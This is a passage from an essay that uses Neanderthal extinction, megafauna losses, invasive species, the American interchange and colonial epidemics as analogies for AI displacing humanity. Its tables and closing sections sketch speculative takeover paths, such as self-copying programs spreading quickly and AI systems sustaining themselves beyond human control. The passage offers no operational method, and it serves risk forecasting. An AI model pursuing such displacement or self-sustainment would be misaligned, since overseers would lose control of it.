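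*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) estimated from DNA that the Neanderthals' breeding population shrank rapidly after about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. The timing fits the arrival of modern humans, but the climate was also changing abruptly then.

### Culture, chance, small numbers or climate

Since dates can't separate these causes, researchers have built models to test which of them could have been enough to cause the extinction. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. Each population has a level of culture, such as the quality of its tools, which affects how many people it can support, and a larger population can in turn sustain a higher level. In the model, a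 small group of modern humans with more advanced culture can push out a larger group of Neanderthals, even if both have the same mental abilities. The model assumes, rather than shows, that modern humans had the more advanced culture, and a sizable minority of archaeologists dispute that they did.

Modern humans might not have needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals, according to *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017). In its model, bands of both species live in Europe. At each step one band dies out, and a copy of another band, chosen at random, takes its place. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa. Neanderthals eventually disappear for good because, unlike modern humans, they have no population outside Europe to replenish them.

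Kolodny and Feldman also checked whether modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals fast enough in this way. They assumed that Europe had 5,000 people in bands of 50 and that the two species coexisted for 12,000 years. The dates would contradict the model only if a territory passed from one band to another less than once in about 500 years. In the model, modern humans were still more likely to prevail when bands also migrated from Europe to Africa, as long as Africa had the larger population.

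Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, replied that chance is too slow. They simulated 50 bands of each species in a line, with one border between the species. When a band at the border died, its neighbours competed for the space. If each side was equally likely to win, modern humans replaced Neanderthals in only about half the runs, and replacement took about 250,000 steps. If modern humans won 55% of the contests, they almost always replaced Neanderthals, in about 50,000 steps. For the slower process to fit into 10,000 years, the average band would have to last four years, which is too short to raise a child. With a more plausible 20 years per band, replacement by chance would take at least 50,000 years.

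Part of the disagreement probably comes from geography. In Kolodny and Feldman's main model any band in Europe can replace any other, whereas if bands are arranged in a line, only those at the border can change the balance. Shultz and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is that one-way migration may already assume some advantage for modern humans, since they could settle in Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals couldn't settle in theirs. Shultz and colleagues add that modern humans replaced Neanderthals, Denisovans (another ancient human group) and archaic Africans. If each contest were a coin toss, modern humans would win all three only one time in eight.

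A third model leaves modern humans out altogether. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers and asked whether small numbers alone could end them. Inbreeding rarely did, except in groups of about 50. A greater danger was the Allee effect, in which people in a sparse population have fewer children because partners are harder to find. The model represents it as:

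*share of women giving birth in a year = 33% × N / (N + A)*

N is the population size and A is the strength of the effect. When A is 0, women give birth every three years on average. When N is 1,000 and A is 301, the share of women who give birth each year falls to about 25%, or one birth per woman every four years. All ten simulated populations with these values died out within 10,000 years. Average birth intervals among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so four years is within the normal range.

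But Neanderthal populations had been small for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans arrived, and they died out soon after. Vaesen and colleagues argue that a small population can survive for a very long time before a run of bad luck ends it. They also suggest that modern humans could have cut Neanderthal groups off from one another simply by settling between them. The newer genetic evidence gives little support to the idea that Neanderthals declined slowly through inbreeding. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) found no significant rise in harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals.

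Small changes can also drive a small population extinct. In the model from *Living on the edge* (2019), Neanderthals died out in less than 2,000 years if the survival of the youngest children fell by less than 1.5%, and in 10,000 years if it fell by 0.4%. Archaeologists would struggle to find the cause of such a small change. If modern humans made food slightly harder to get, they could have driven the Neanderthals extinct without leaving any sign of conflict.

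In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann compared climate change and competition with modern humans as causes. He simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across Eurasia as temperature and vegetation changed, and switched the possible causes on and off. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not eliminate Neanderthals everywhere. He could reproduce their disappearance realistically only by making modern humans considerably better at using scarce food. The model doesn't include a reason for this advantage, but the IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, lists better hunting, resistance to disease and higher fertility as possibilities. The center also points out that Neanderthals had already survived even larger climate shifts.

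Timmermann's result agrees with that of Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, who combined data from archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008). They found that the two groups lived in similar environments, and that the spread of modern humans explained the Neanderthals' retreat in south-western Europe better than climate did. Still, if a model matches the dates only when modern humans are given an advantage, that doesn't prove they had one, because other models match the dates without it.

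The choice between these explanations affects what we can learn about AI:

| Model | Advantage given to modern humans | What would carry over to AI if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | More advanced culture | AI could displace people from a small start if its knowledge and its numbers increased each other |
| Kolodny and Feldman | None, but they keep arriving | AI could fail many times and still replace people, because developers can build another system |
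| Vaesen and colleagues | None, and no competition | Very little, because there are billions of people |
| Timmermann | Better use of scarce food | AI could displace people if it made better use of resources that both need |

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) surveyed 216 researchers for *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* and found that demography was the favoured explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. Currie and Meneganzin (2022) argue in *Not by demography alone* that demography can't be separated from competition and environment. A population may be small because competitors take its food, and a rival that would barely affect a large population can wipe out a small one. The survey result therefore doesn't by itself make the Neanderthals a poor precedent for AI. The most reasonable reading is that modern humans contributed to the end of a population that was already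 vulnerable. How much they contributed, and whether they were more intelligent than the Neanderthals, remains unknown.

Some Neanderthals may also have been absorbed rather than outcompeted. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) shows how repeated small immigrations of modern humans could have diluted Neanderthal genes until no separate population was left. About 2–3% of the ancestry of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals. AI can't interbreed with people, so this kind of absorption has no direct equivalent, although Altman's idea of merging with machines comes close.

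### Other human species

One species is a very small sample, but all the other species of *Homo* besides ours have died out too. Pasquale Raia and colleagues examined why in *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (One Earth, 2020). They matched more than 2,700 archaeological records with reconstructions of past climate to estimate the conditions in which each species could live. *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals all lost a large part of their suitable climate shortly before they died out. They concluded that climate change was the main cause, and that competition with modern humans probably made matters worse for the Neanderthals.

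Their method can show that a species was under stress when it disappeared, but not that it would have survived in a stable climate. The fossil record is also thin, so the most recent known bone may be much older than the last individual. Their conclusion about Neanderthals conflicts with Timmermann's, largely because the two teams represented climate and competition differently.

The study still weakens the simple argument for the new-species view that counts every lost human species as a victim of modern humans. *Homo erectus*, for example, seems to have died out in Java more than 100,000 years ago, before there is clear evidence of modern humans there. A forecaster could instead count only species that were alive when modern humans reached them. None of those survives as a separate population, but there are only a few, and researchers dispute the cause of each extinction.

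### The loss of large animals

Large animals provide many more cases. In *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (2004), Anthony Barnosky and colleagues reviewed the extinctions of mammals weighing more than about 44 kilograms, counting them by genus (a group of closely related species). Most of the losses came between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago.

| Region | Approximate share of large-mammal genera lost | Animals' earlier experience of humans |
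|---|---|---|
| Australia | 88% | None before modern humans |
| South America | 83% | None before modern humans |
| North America | 72% | None before modern humans |
| Eurasia | 36% | Other human species for over a million years |
| Africa | 18% | Present throughout human evolution |

The losses were greatest where animals had never met humans of any kind. African animals had time to evolve alongside human hunters, which may explain why more of them survived. Most small mammals also survived, so the shares lost would be much lower if researchers counted every species.

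People could have wiped out large animals without intending to. Suppose that a population of 10,000 large animals breeds so slowly that it can grow by only 3% a year, which is 300 animals in the first year. If hunters kill 400 every year, the population falls slowly at first and then faster, because fewer animals have fewer young. It disappears in under 50 years. Hunters who also lived on deer or fish could survive as the large animals became rare, and might never notice that they were wiping out a species.

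Other researchers blame the climate. In the Americas, many large animals disappeared as the last ice age ended, when temperatures and vegetation were changing quickly. Mathew Stewart and colleagues reported in 2021 that the decline of large animals in North America followed changes in temperature rather than growth in the human population. Fossil footprints in New Mexico may be more than 20,000 years old. If they are, people lived in North America for thousands of years before most of the losses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hunters wiped out the animals soon after arriving.

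The main difficulty for the climate explanation is that many of the same animals had survived earlier ice ages and the warm periods between them. Islands provide a further test. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after they disappeared from the American mainland, and died out only around the time people arrived. In New Zealand, the moa, which were giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people's arrival some 700 years ago, long after the ice age.

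Recent syntheses mostly favour a human cause. Juraj Bergman and colleagues (2023) used the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals to reconstruct their past population sizes, and found that declines matched the spread of modern humans better than they matched changes in climate. Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024) and also found strong support for human causes. They reported that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing at least a tonne survive. Climate may still explain some of the timing, since species already under stress are easier to drive to extinction.

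The extinctions of large animals are stronger evidence for the new-species view than the Neanderthals are, because the pattern recurs across several continents and many islands. But people, unlike mammoths, keep records of births, deaths, land and energy, so they could notice a slow decline and respond, provided they still had the power to do so.

### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

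According to the second-species argument, humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. The Neanderthal record gives some reason to doubt this. Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) notes that Neanderthals and modern humans had brains essentially the same size, and that Neanderthals seem to have been capable of many advanced behaviours. If culture was the deciding difference, we can learn little about raw intelligence from the contest between the two species.

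In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued more broadly that humans succeed through culture, by learning from one another and building up knowledge that no individual could work out alone. He cites experiments in which apes and children aged about two and a half took the same tests. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space and quantity, but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

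Henrich also describes explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. They ate nardoo, a fern, as the local Yandruwandha people did, but Henrich thinks they left out steps that made it safe. Both men died. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha but lacked knowledge that had taken generations to develop.

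Henrich believes that population size matters as well, because a larger group has more people who might improve a technique and more people to learn it from. Tasmania is his best-known example. After rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland, its few thousand people stopped making some complex tools, and Henrich argued that the population was too small to preserve the skills. But Krist Vaesen and others argued in 2016 that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and complex culture. The case that accumulated knowledge matters is therefore stronger than the case that population size does.

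In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the writer Magnus Vinding applies similar reasoning to AI. He distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals in general, which also depends on tools, energy and other people. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Cleverer people could improve the machines, but many already run at 15–40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. On this view, comparing humans with chimpanzees is misleading, because a person with a rifle and a map relies on the work of millions of others. Someone who had grown up alone in a forest would not dominate the chimpanzees there.

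This is a good objection to the claim that a single brilliant machine would automatically rule, but a weaker one to the second-species argument as a whole. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but they have never built up knowledge on anything like the human scale, and the obvious explanation is a difference in their minds. Intelligence may have mattered mainly because it made accumulated culture possible, in which case it is still part of the cause.

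AI also wouldn't have to build a culture from nothing, because language models start with much of what people have written down. When one AI system learns something, its developers can transfer the result to every other copy, whereas a skilled hunter has to teach each apprentice separately. With the hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky imagined, AI would have both of Henrich's ingredients, a large population and very accurate learning. Gilpin and colleagues modelled a feedback loop in which knowledge supports more individuals, who then produce more knowledge. With both ingredients, this loop could run much faster in AI than it did among humans.

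How much faster AI could learn depends on where the knowledge comes from. Vinding points out that AlphaZero's rapid mastery of chess relied on hardware that people had developed over decades. Some lessons come only from the real world, as the developers of self-driving cars found. An AI breeding a better crop or learning what makes a factory safe would have to wait for the plants to grow or the machines to wear out. AI could share such lessons instantly once it had them, but copying them wouldn't speed up the experiments.

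The comparison with Neanderthals also depends on whether people can use what AI learns. Vinding argues that advances in AI have so far increased what humans can do, because people use the machines. A doctor can use a treatment that an AI discovered, whereas a chimpanzee can't learn from a library. If AI systems built up knowledge that people couldn't understand, or that the systems didn't share, people would be closer to the Neanderthals in Gilpin's model, who competed with a culture that grew faster than their own.

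## Invasive species

Researchers can study only a few lost human species, but people have carried tens of thousands of plants and animals to new regions, often leaving a record of what arrived and when. These introductions are the largest set of cases for forecasting how newcomers fare. Hendrycks compares AI to an invasive species, meaning one that people moved to a new region, where it spread and does harm. The rate of harm among invasive species is therefore 100% by definition. The better reference class is all introduced species, including those that failed to spread or did no harm.

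### How many newcomers succeed

A species becomes invasive in stages. People transport it beyond its native range, on purpose or by accident, and it escapes or they release it. It becomes established if its population can then sustain itself without human help, and after that it may spread and do harm. In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out the "tens rule", that roughly one species in ten gets through each stage. Out of 1,000 species transported, 100 would reach the wild, 10 would become established and one would become a pest.

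Most tests of the rule have not supported it. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) collected 74 tests and counted a result as support if between 5% and 20% of species got through a stage of invasion. Only 28% of the tests met that standard.

Introduced vertebrates become invasive much more often than the tens rule predicts. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covered every freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent. People had introduced about 5% of these species across the Atlantic. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread, so roughly one introduced species in four became invasive, compared with the one in a hundred that the tens rule predicts.

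Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, used data from hundreds of places to test the last stage, in which established plants become invasive. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary by NE CASC, the climate research centre that worked on the study, reports that an average of 17–25% of established plants become invasive. The share reached 33% on tropical islands and fell to 7.2% in some mainland regions.

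These rates also depend on how long after introduction people measure them. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, found that 5% of 7,866 ornamental plant species grown in Hawaii had established themselves in the wild. The share was 31% among the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier and about 2% among the rest. Gardeners may have planted the older species more widely, but some of the gap is probably due to the time plants take to establish themselves, and many that look harmless today may later cause harm.

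Missing records bias the estimates in the other direction, because people are more likely to remember a bird that became common than one that died out within a year of its release. In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) compared the records for those two places with an earlier study and concluded that unreported failures had made introduced birds look more successful than they were. Williamson was defending his own rule, but this problem affects any count of newcomers.

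A forecaster could reasonably put the chance that an introduced species becomes invasive at anywhere from 1% to 25%, depending on the kind of organism, the place and the time allowed. That range is too wide to give a useful probability for AI. But most introduced species fail to establish themselves or settle in without spreading far, which rules out the idea that newcomers nearly always take over.

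### The damage done by successful invaders

In 2023 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, published an assessment of invasive species. *Curbing the major and growing threats from invasive alien species is urgent* (2024) describes it as the first comprehensive global review of the subject. IPBES counted more than 37,000 species that people had established outside their native ranges, and found evidence of harm from more than 3,500 of them, about one in ten. It estimated that invasive species cost over $423 billion in 2019.

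IPBES also reported that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions, but were the only known cause in 16%. The figures differ because extinctions often have several causes. Settlers who brought rats to an island usually also cut down its forests and hunted its birds.

For *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (2016), Tim Doherty and colleagues searched the international Red List of threatened species for every case in which experts had named an introduced mammal as a threat. Just 30 species of predator, including cats, rats, dogs and pigs, had contributed to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of the known modern extinctions in those groups. The count shows how much damage a few introduced species can do, but we can't tell from it how many of the 142 species would have survived if the predators had been absent and other threats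 had remained.

Tim Blackburn and colleagues (2004) instead compared 220 oceanic islands and found that birds were more likely to have died out where Europeans had introduced more species of predatory mammal. The number of predator species did not predict how many of the remaining birds were in danger, and the team suggested this was because the most vulnerable birds had already died out. Critics replied that islands with more introduced predators might also have lost more of their habitat, which a comparison between islands can't easily rule out.

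Removing the predators provides stronger evidence. Holly Jones and colleagues reported in 2016 that eradicating invasive mammals had benefited 236 native species on 181 islands. These species benefited before the lost forests could grow back, so the predators must have been doing much of the harm.

Introduced competitors have caused far fewer extinctions than introduced predators. New Zealand has about as many established foreign plants as native ones, roughly 2,000 of each, but Dov Sax and Steven Gaines (2008) counted only three native plants that had died out. On islands generally, they found that introduced predators had exterminated many animals, while introduced plants had exterminated few of their competitors. Some native plants may still be declining slowly towards extinction. Even so, AI would have no reason to eat people but might compete with them for land and energy, so the loss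 of island birds to predators is a poor guide to how that competition would go.

### Why some newcomers win

A species that moves to a new region often leaves its diseases and predators behind. Prickly pear cactus spread over more than 20 million hectares of Australia because little there could eat it. In the 1920s the government released a South American moth whose caterpillars feed on the plant, and most of the cactus was gone within a decade.

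Other invasive species meet prey that never evolved a defence against them. The brown tree snake, for example, reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The birds had nowhere else to go, and such isolation is one reason so many of the world's recorded extinctions took place on islands.

Jeschke and colleagues also counted how often published tests supported several explanations for successful invasions. The last column gives a possible equivalent for AI.

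| Explanation | Tests | Share in support | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier invaders help later ones | 30 | 77% | Companies adapt their networks to one AI system, which makes it easier for others to operate |
| The newcomer has a weapon that natives have never met | 23 | 74% | AI uses a form of attack or persuasion that people can't yet resist |
| The newcomer has left its enemies behind | 106 | 54% | No rival or government is able to limit the AI |
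| Communities with more species resist invaders better | 129 | 29% | Many separate institutions and AI systems keep a new one in check |
| Islands are easier to invade than continents | 9 | 11% | None that is obvious, since people live on every continent |

The explanations with the most support involve a mismatch between the newcomer and the place it enters. However, all the tests of the novel weapons hypothesis concerned land plants, and support for the explanations fell as researchers published more studies. The poor result for islands rests on nine tests, mostly of birds, and later plant data point the other way. The island result is also consistent with the record of island extinctions, because each invader may harm native species more on an island even if invaders become established there no more easily than elsewhere.

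None of these advantages requires greater intelligence. The snake on Guam didn't outwit the birds, and a cactus has no brain. *Invaders on the Wing*, a review of a book on introduced birds, notes wide agreement that a species is more likely to establish itself when people release more individuals, whereas earlier studies had generally found no link with the traits of the species. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2005) did find a link, which supports the second-species argument a little. Across more than 600 introductions of birds, species with larger brains for their size did better, presumably because they could adjust to unfamiliar surroundings. Intelligence seems to help a newcomer, but it is neither necessary nor enough.

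These findings are only partly reassuring about AI, because an AI that was less capable than people overall could still do great damage if it had one ability that people were unprepared for.

### Moravec and the joining of the Americas

The best-known biological invasion in writing about AI happened without human help, when mammals walked from North America into South America. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used it as an example in his book *Robot* (1999), where he wrote that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". In his account, marsupials (mammals that typically raise their young in a pouch) filled South America while the sea separated it from North America, and they included counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama joined the two continents, northern placental mammals moved in. They had slightly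 better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years they eliminated nearly all the southern marsupials.

Moravec expected robots to outcompete people in a completely free market, as some invasive species have outcompeted native ones. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would push up prices until people could no longer afford to live, even if nobody attacked them. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries and using the money to support people. Korinek later modelled much the same mechanism.

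Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage at length in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an April 2000 essay in Wired. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and was fairly content for them to take over. Joy was alarmed and argued that people should give up some lines of research. His essay brought the South American example to a far larger audience.

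The fossils support only part of Moravec's story. Northern mammals did fare better. About half of South America's living mammal genera descend from them, while about a tenth of North America's descend from southern ones. But most of South America's large plant-eaters, including ground sloths and native hoofed animals, were placental mammals, so the contest was not between placentals and marsupials. The exchange also took millions of years. Ground sloths had reached North America, and relatives of the raccoon had reached South America, long before the land bridge was complete about three million years ago. More than 100 species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in the Americas, and one has spread north as far as Canada.

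The "tigers" are the most serious problem for his argument. South America's large predators included sparassodonts, marsupial-like animals, one of which had sabre teeth. Francisco Prevosti and colleagues (2013) found that these predators had declined and died out before the large northern cats and dogs arrived, so the newcomers can't have outcompeted them.

In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2020), Juan Carrillo and colleagues used the fossil record to estimate rates of migration and extinction. They found that the exchange became one-sided mainly because native South American mammals died out at an unusually high rate, which left fewer of them to move north. This fits Moravec's account, but it doesn't show what caused the extinctions, and the climate was changing as well. Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian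 Svenning had suggested in 2016 that southern mammals were more vulnerable to predators. If so, the exchange resembled Guam more than a competition for resources.

Moravec's general rule that better competitors almost always exterminate the species they meet therefore fails. The American exchange is evidence only that newcomers can come to make up much of a continent's fauna, and that some native species do badly when newcomers arrive.

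### Early and late control

People can often remove an invader while it is rare. In 1984 divers found about a square metre of a tropical seaweed, *Caulerpa taxifolia*, growing below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco. Nobody removed it, and it spread over thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean seabed. When divers found the same seaweed in a Californian lagoon in 2000, a team began covering it with tarpaulins and pumping chlorine underneath within weeks. The team successfully removed the seaweed after six years of work, which cost about $7 million.

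Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn (2002) found a similar pattern in Californian campaigns against weeds. Professionals could usually eradicate an infestation smaller than one hectare. They succeeded with about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Costs rose steeply with size. Late eradication is easier where the sea stops the invader from spreading. IPBES reported that 88% of eradication programmes on islands succeeded.

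Governments still spend most of their invasive-species money after a species has arrived. Ross Cuthbert and colleagues (2022) totaled reliable reports of spending since 1960 and found $2.8 billion for prevention and $72.7 billion for managing species that had already arrived. Recorded damage came to more than $1.1 trillion. These totals don't prove that another dollar of prevention would have saved many dollars of damage, because there is no record of the damage that prevented invasions would have caused. The seaweed and weed cases are better evidence for acting early, because they show the same task becoming harder as the invader spreads.

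The period in which removal is easy could be much shorter for AI than for an invasive species. A weed takes years to cover 1,000 hectares, while a program that can copy itself might reach thousands of computers in a day.

### What introduced species can tell us about AI

An AI system that runs only while people pay for its servers is like a garden plant that dies when nobody waters it. In ecological terms, it has arrived but not established itself. The rates for later stages of invasion would apply only to AI systems that could sustain themselves without human help. A forecaster would first have to estimate how likely such systems are, which can't be done from the record of plants and animals.

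It is also unclear what should count as one introduction. If each new AI system had an independent 1% chance of becoming a serious invader, the chance that at least one of 100 systems did so would be 63%. But the chances would not be independent, because developers copy one another's designs and learn from one another's failures. A low risk from each system could still add up to a high overall risk, or the same few facts about AI could make nearly all systems safe or nearly all dangerous.

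The closest match to AI may be the insects and other organisms that scientists release to control weeds. People choose them for a task, test them, and release them in large numbers. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* cites an establishment rate of 61% for such organisms, far above the roughly 10% that the tens rule predicts. It found recorded harm to other plants from 8.4% of the organisms released, and moderate to massive harm from only 0.8%. These low rates of harm are encouraging for people who think careful developers can control what they make, but scientists choose these organisms because they attack one weed and almost nothing else, while AI companies are trying to build systems that can do nearly everything.

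An introduced species can also devastate a native one without driving it extinct. In the early twentieth century, an Asian fungus reached North America and killed several billion American chestnuts, which had been among the most common trees in the eastern forests. The species survives mostly as shoots that grow from old roots and are killed by the fungus before they mature. A comparable outcome for humans would count as displacement.

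Some biologists think the word "invasion" does harm even in ecology. In Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk*, the journalist Carlyn Zwarenstein describes a 2025 dispute over whether researchers should compare biological invasions with human migration. One group saw useful parallels. Others replied that the comparison was scientifically flawed and that politicians could exploit it. Zwarenstein sides with the critics because humans are a single species, so migration does not introduce a new kind of organism. She also cites Cynthia Taylor and Bryan Dewsbury, who argued in 2018 that military metaphors mix facts with values and encourage militaristic responses.

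The objection to military language carries over to AI, though the objection about migrants doesn't directly, because AI would be a new kind of thing. "Invader" suggests an enemy with a plan, but the snake on Guam was only feeding, and it takes evidence to establish whether an AI system has hostile aims. The word also draws attention away from the people who brought the newcomer. Laura Meyerson, one of the biologists who objected to the comparison with migrants, points out that in invasion science, people introduce the organisms. With AI, the companies that build and release it play that role, and they can decide not to build or release it.

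## Disease in the outcomes of colonial contact

Europeans brought smallpox and measles to the Americas mostly by accident, much as people carried snakes and rats to islands. People who compare AI to European conquerors are usually thinking of advantages such as better weapons, ships or planning, not disease. If disease killed most of the indigenous population, the conquest is weaker evidence of what a more capable newcomer can do.

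### How far the population fell

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492. The first comprehensive census of Mexico dates from 1568, almost 50 years after the Spanish arrived. Researchers therefore estimate earlier populations from tribute lists, reports of army sizes, baptism records and the remains of houses and fields. Each method needs assumptions, and small changes to them can change the estimate greatly. One well-known calculation from tribute records put the population of central Mexico at 25.3 million. A critic who examined the uncertainties in that method concluded that the answer could be anything from 2.2 to 28 million.

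Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published estimates of the population of seven regions of the Americas before European contact. They added up every possible combination of the regional figures and arrived at a total of 60.5 million people, with the middle half of the results between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They gave every study equal weight, whatever its quality, so this range mainly measures how much researchers disagree.

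The study's population figure for 1600 rests on much less evidence than its figure for 1492. It is six million, the median of a few estimates for the whole hemisphere. Subtracting this from the 1492 estimate of 60.5 million gives a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90% of the population. The study's range for the loss, 87–92%, reflects uncertainty about the 1492 population but hardly any about the 1600 population. The study also cites estimates of up to 14.4 million survivors in the seventeenth century, which would make the loss 76%.

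Twentieth-century estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 ranged from Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million to Henry Dobyns's upper figure of 112.5 million. William Denevan's estimate of 53.9 million drew on many regional studies. The table shows the loss each estimate implies if six million people remained in 1600.

| Estimate | People in 1492 | Implied loss by 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 29% |
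| Denevan | 53.9 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns | 112.5 million | 95% |

For estimates of the pre-contact population above about 40 million, the choice of estimate greatly changes the number of deaths but only slightly changes the percentage of people who died. Newson (1993) reported in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* that most researchers rejected the lowest figures and few accepted the highest. Dobyns's figure is not evidence of how deadly the epidemics were, because he calculated it from an assumed death rate, multiplying the number of survivors by 20 or 25.

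Genetic evidence has lowered some local estimates. In 2021 Daniel Fernandes and colleagues used ancient DNA to estimate that only a few tens of thousands of people lived on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico before contact. Most earlier estimates for the Caribbean were between 300,000 and 500,000. The genetic figure may be somewhat low, since a Spanish census of 1508 found 60,000 people on Hispaniola alone.

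Researchers can use pollen in lake sediments to check accounts of the collapse without relying on Spanish records. Koch and colleagues list 14 sites in Central and South America where people had altered the vegetation. Researchers attribute later changes at seven of them to depopulation after Europeans arrived. Land use increased at four others, and people had abandoned the remaining three before 1492. These findings are consistent with a very large but uneven collapse. Written accounts may make it seem more uniform than it was. Crenson reports in *Today's information revolution illuminates diseases spread in the age of discovery* that some researchers think the diseases had a modest, short-lived effect, concentrated where Europeans were present to record it.

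### The virgin-soil thesis

The historian Alfred Crosby gave the standard explanation its modern form in 1976. He described virgin-soil epidemics, which are outbreaks of a disease in a population that has never encountered it and has no acquired immunity. Without that immunity, Native Americans were, in Crosby's words, "immunologically almost defenseless". Smallpox, measles and influenza had long circulated in Europe, Asia and Africa. Many such diseases originated in farm animals, and people in the Americas kept few of them.

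Most Europeans caught smallpox and measles as children, when measles in particular tends to be milder, and the survivors acquired lifelong immunity. In a Mexican town in 1520, nobody of any age had that immunity. The National Library of Medicine's *AD 1520–62* describes entire families who died because everyone fell ill at once and nobody could care for them. Gresham College puts the toll of a single epidemic at 20%, 30% or perhaps 50% of the population.

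Epidemics could also kill a large share of a European population, as happened in Iceland. The island had too few people to keep smallpox in circulation, so when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, few were immune. Estimates of the deaths range from a fifth to more than a third of all Icelanders.

Several new diseases in a row could kill far more people than one. If eight diseases each killed 30% of the people still alive, and nobody was born in between, only about 6% of the original population would remain. The Black Death killed 30–50% of Europeans, but it was one disease, and Europe's population eventually recovered.

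Many later writers added a second claim, that Europeans had inherited resistance through natural selection. The medical historian David Jones examined this claim in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003) and found little support for it. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which left little time for resistance to evolve. Researchers found normal immune responses to measles and several vaccines among isolated peoples of the Amazon. It remains possible that Native Americans' immune genes were unusually alike, so that a virus adapted to one person was well adapted to the next. Crosby gave more weight to hunger and social disruption than to genes, although people often cite him for the opposite view.

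### What ancient DNA has added

An epidemic that broke out in Mexico in 1545 was deadlier than the smallpox of 1520. Nahuatl speakers called it *cocoliztli*, and one estimate is that it killed 80% of the population. Historians argued for more than a century about what the disease was. In 2018 Åshild Vågene and colleagues looked for bacterial DNA in the teeth of 24 people from a cemetery in Oaxaca that archaeologists link to the epidemic. Ten of them carried *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, which causes a fever similar to typhoid. None of the five people they tested from before European contact carried it.

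That makes the bacterium a leading candidate for the cause, but the method couldn't detect viruses that lack DNA, such as measles and influenza, and evidence from one cemetery can't show what killed people across Mexico. If the bacterium was the cause, living conditions mattered a good deal, since this kind of fever usually spreads through contaminated food and water.

Axel Guzmán-Solís and colleagues (2021) recovered hepatitis B virus and parvovirus from burials in colonial Mexico City and traced them to Africa, which suggests that the slave trade brought diseases to Mexico. John Lindo and colleagues (2016) compared the DNA of ancient and living people on the north-west coast of North America. A variant of an immune gene that almost everyone had carried before contact was much less common afterwards, perhaps because its carriers were more likely to die in epidemics. This is some of the best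 evidence for an inherited weakness, but it comes from a few dozen people on one coast.

### Forced labour, hunger and war

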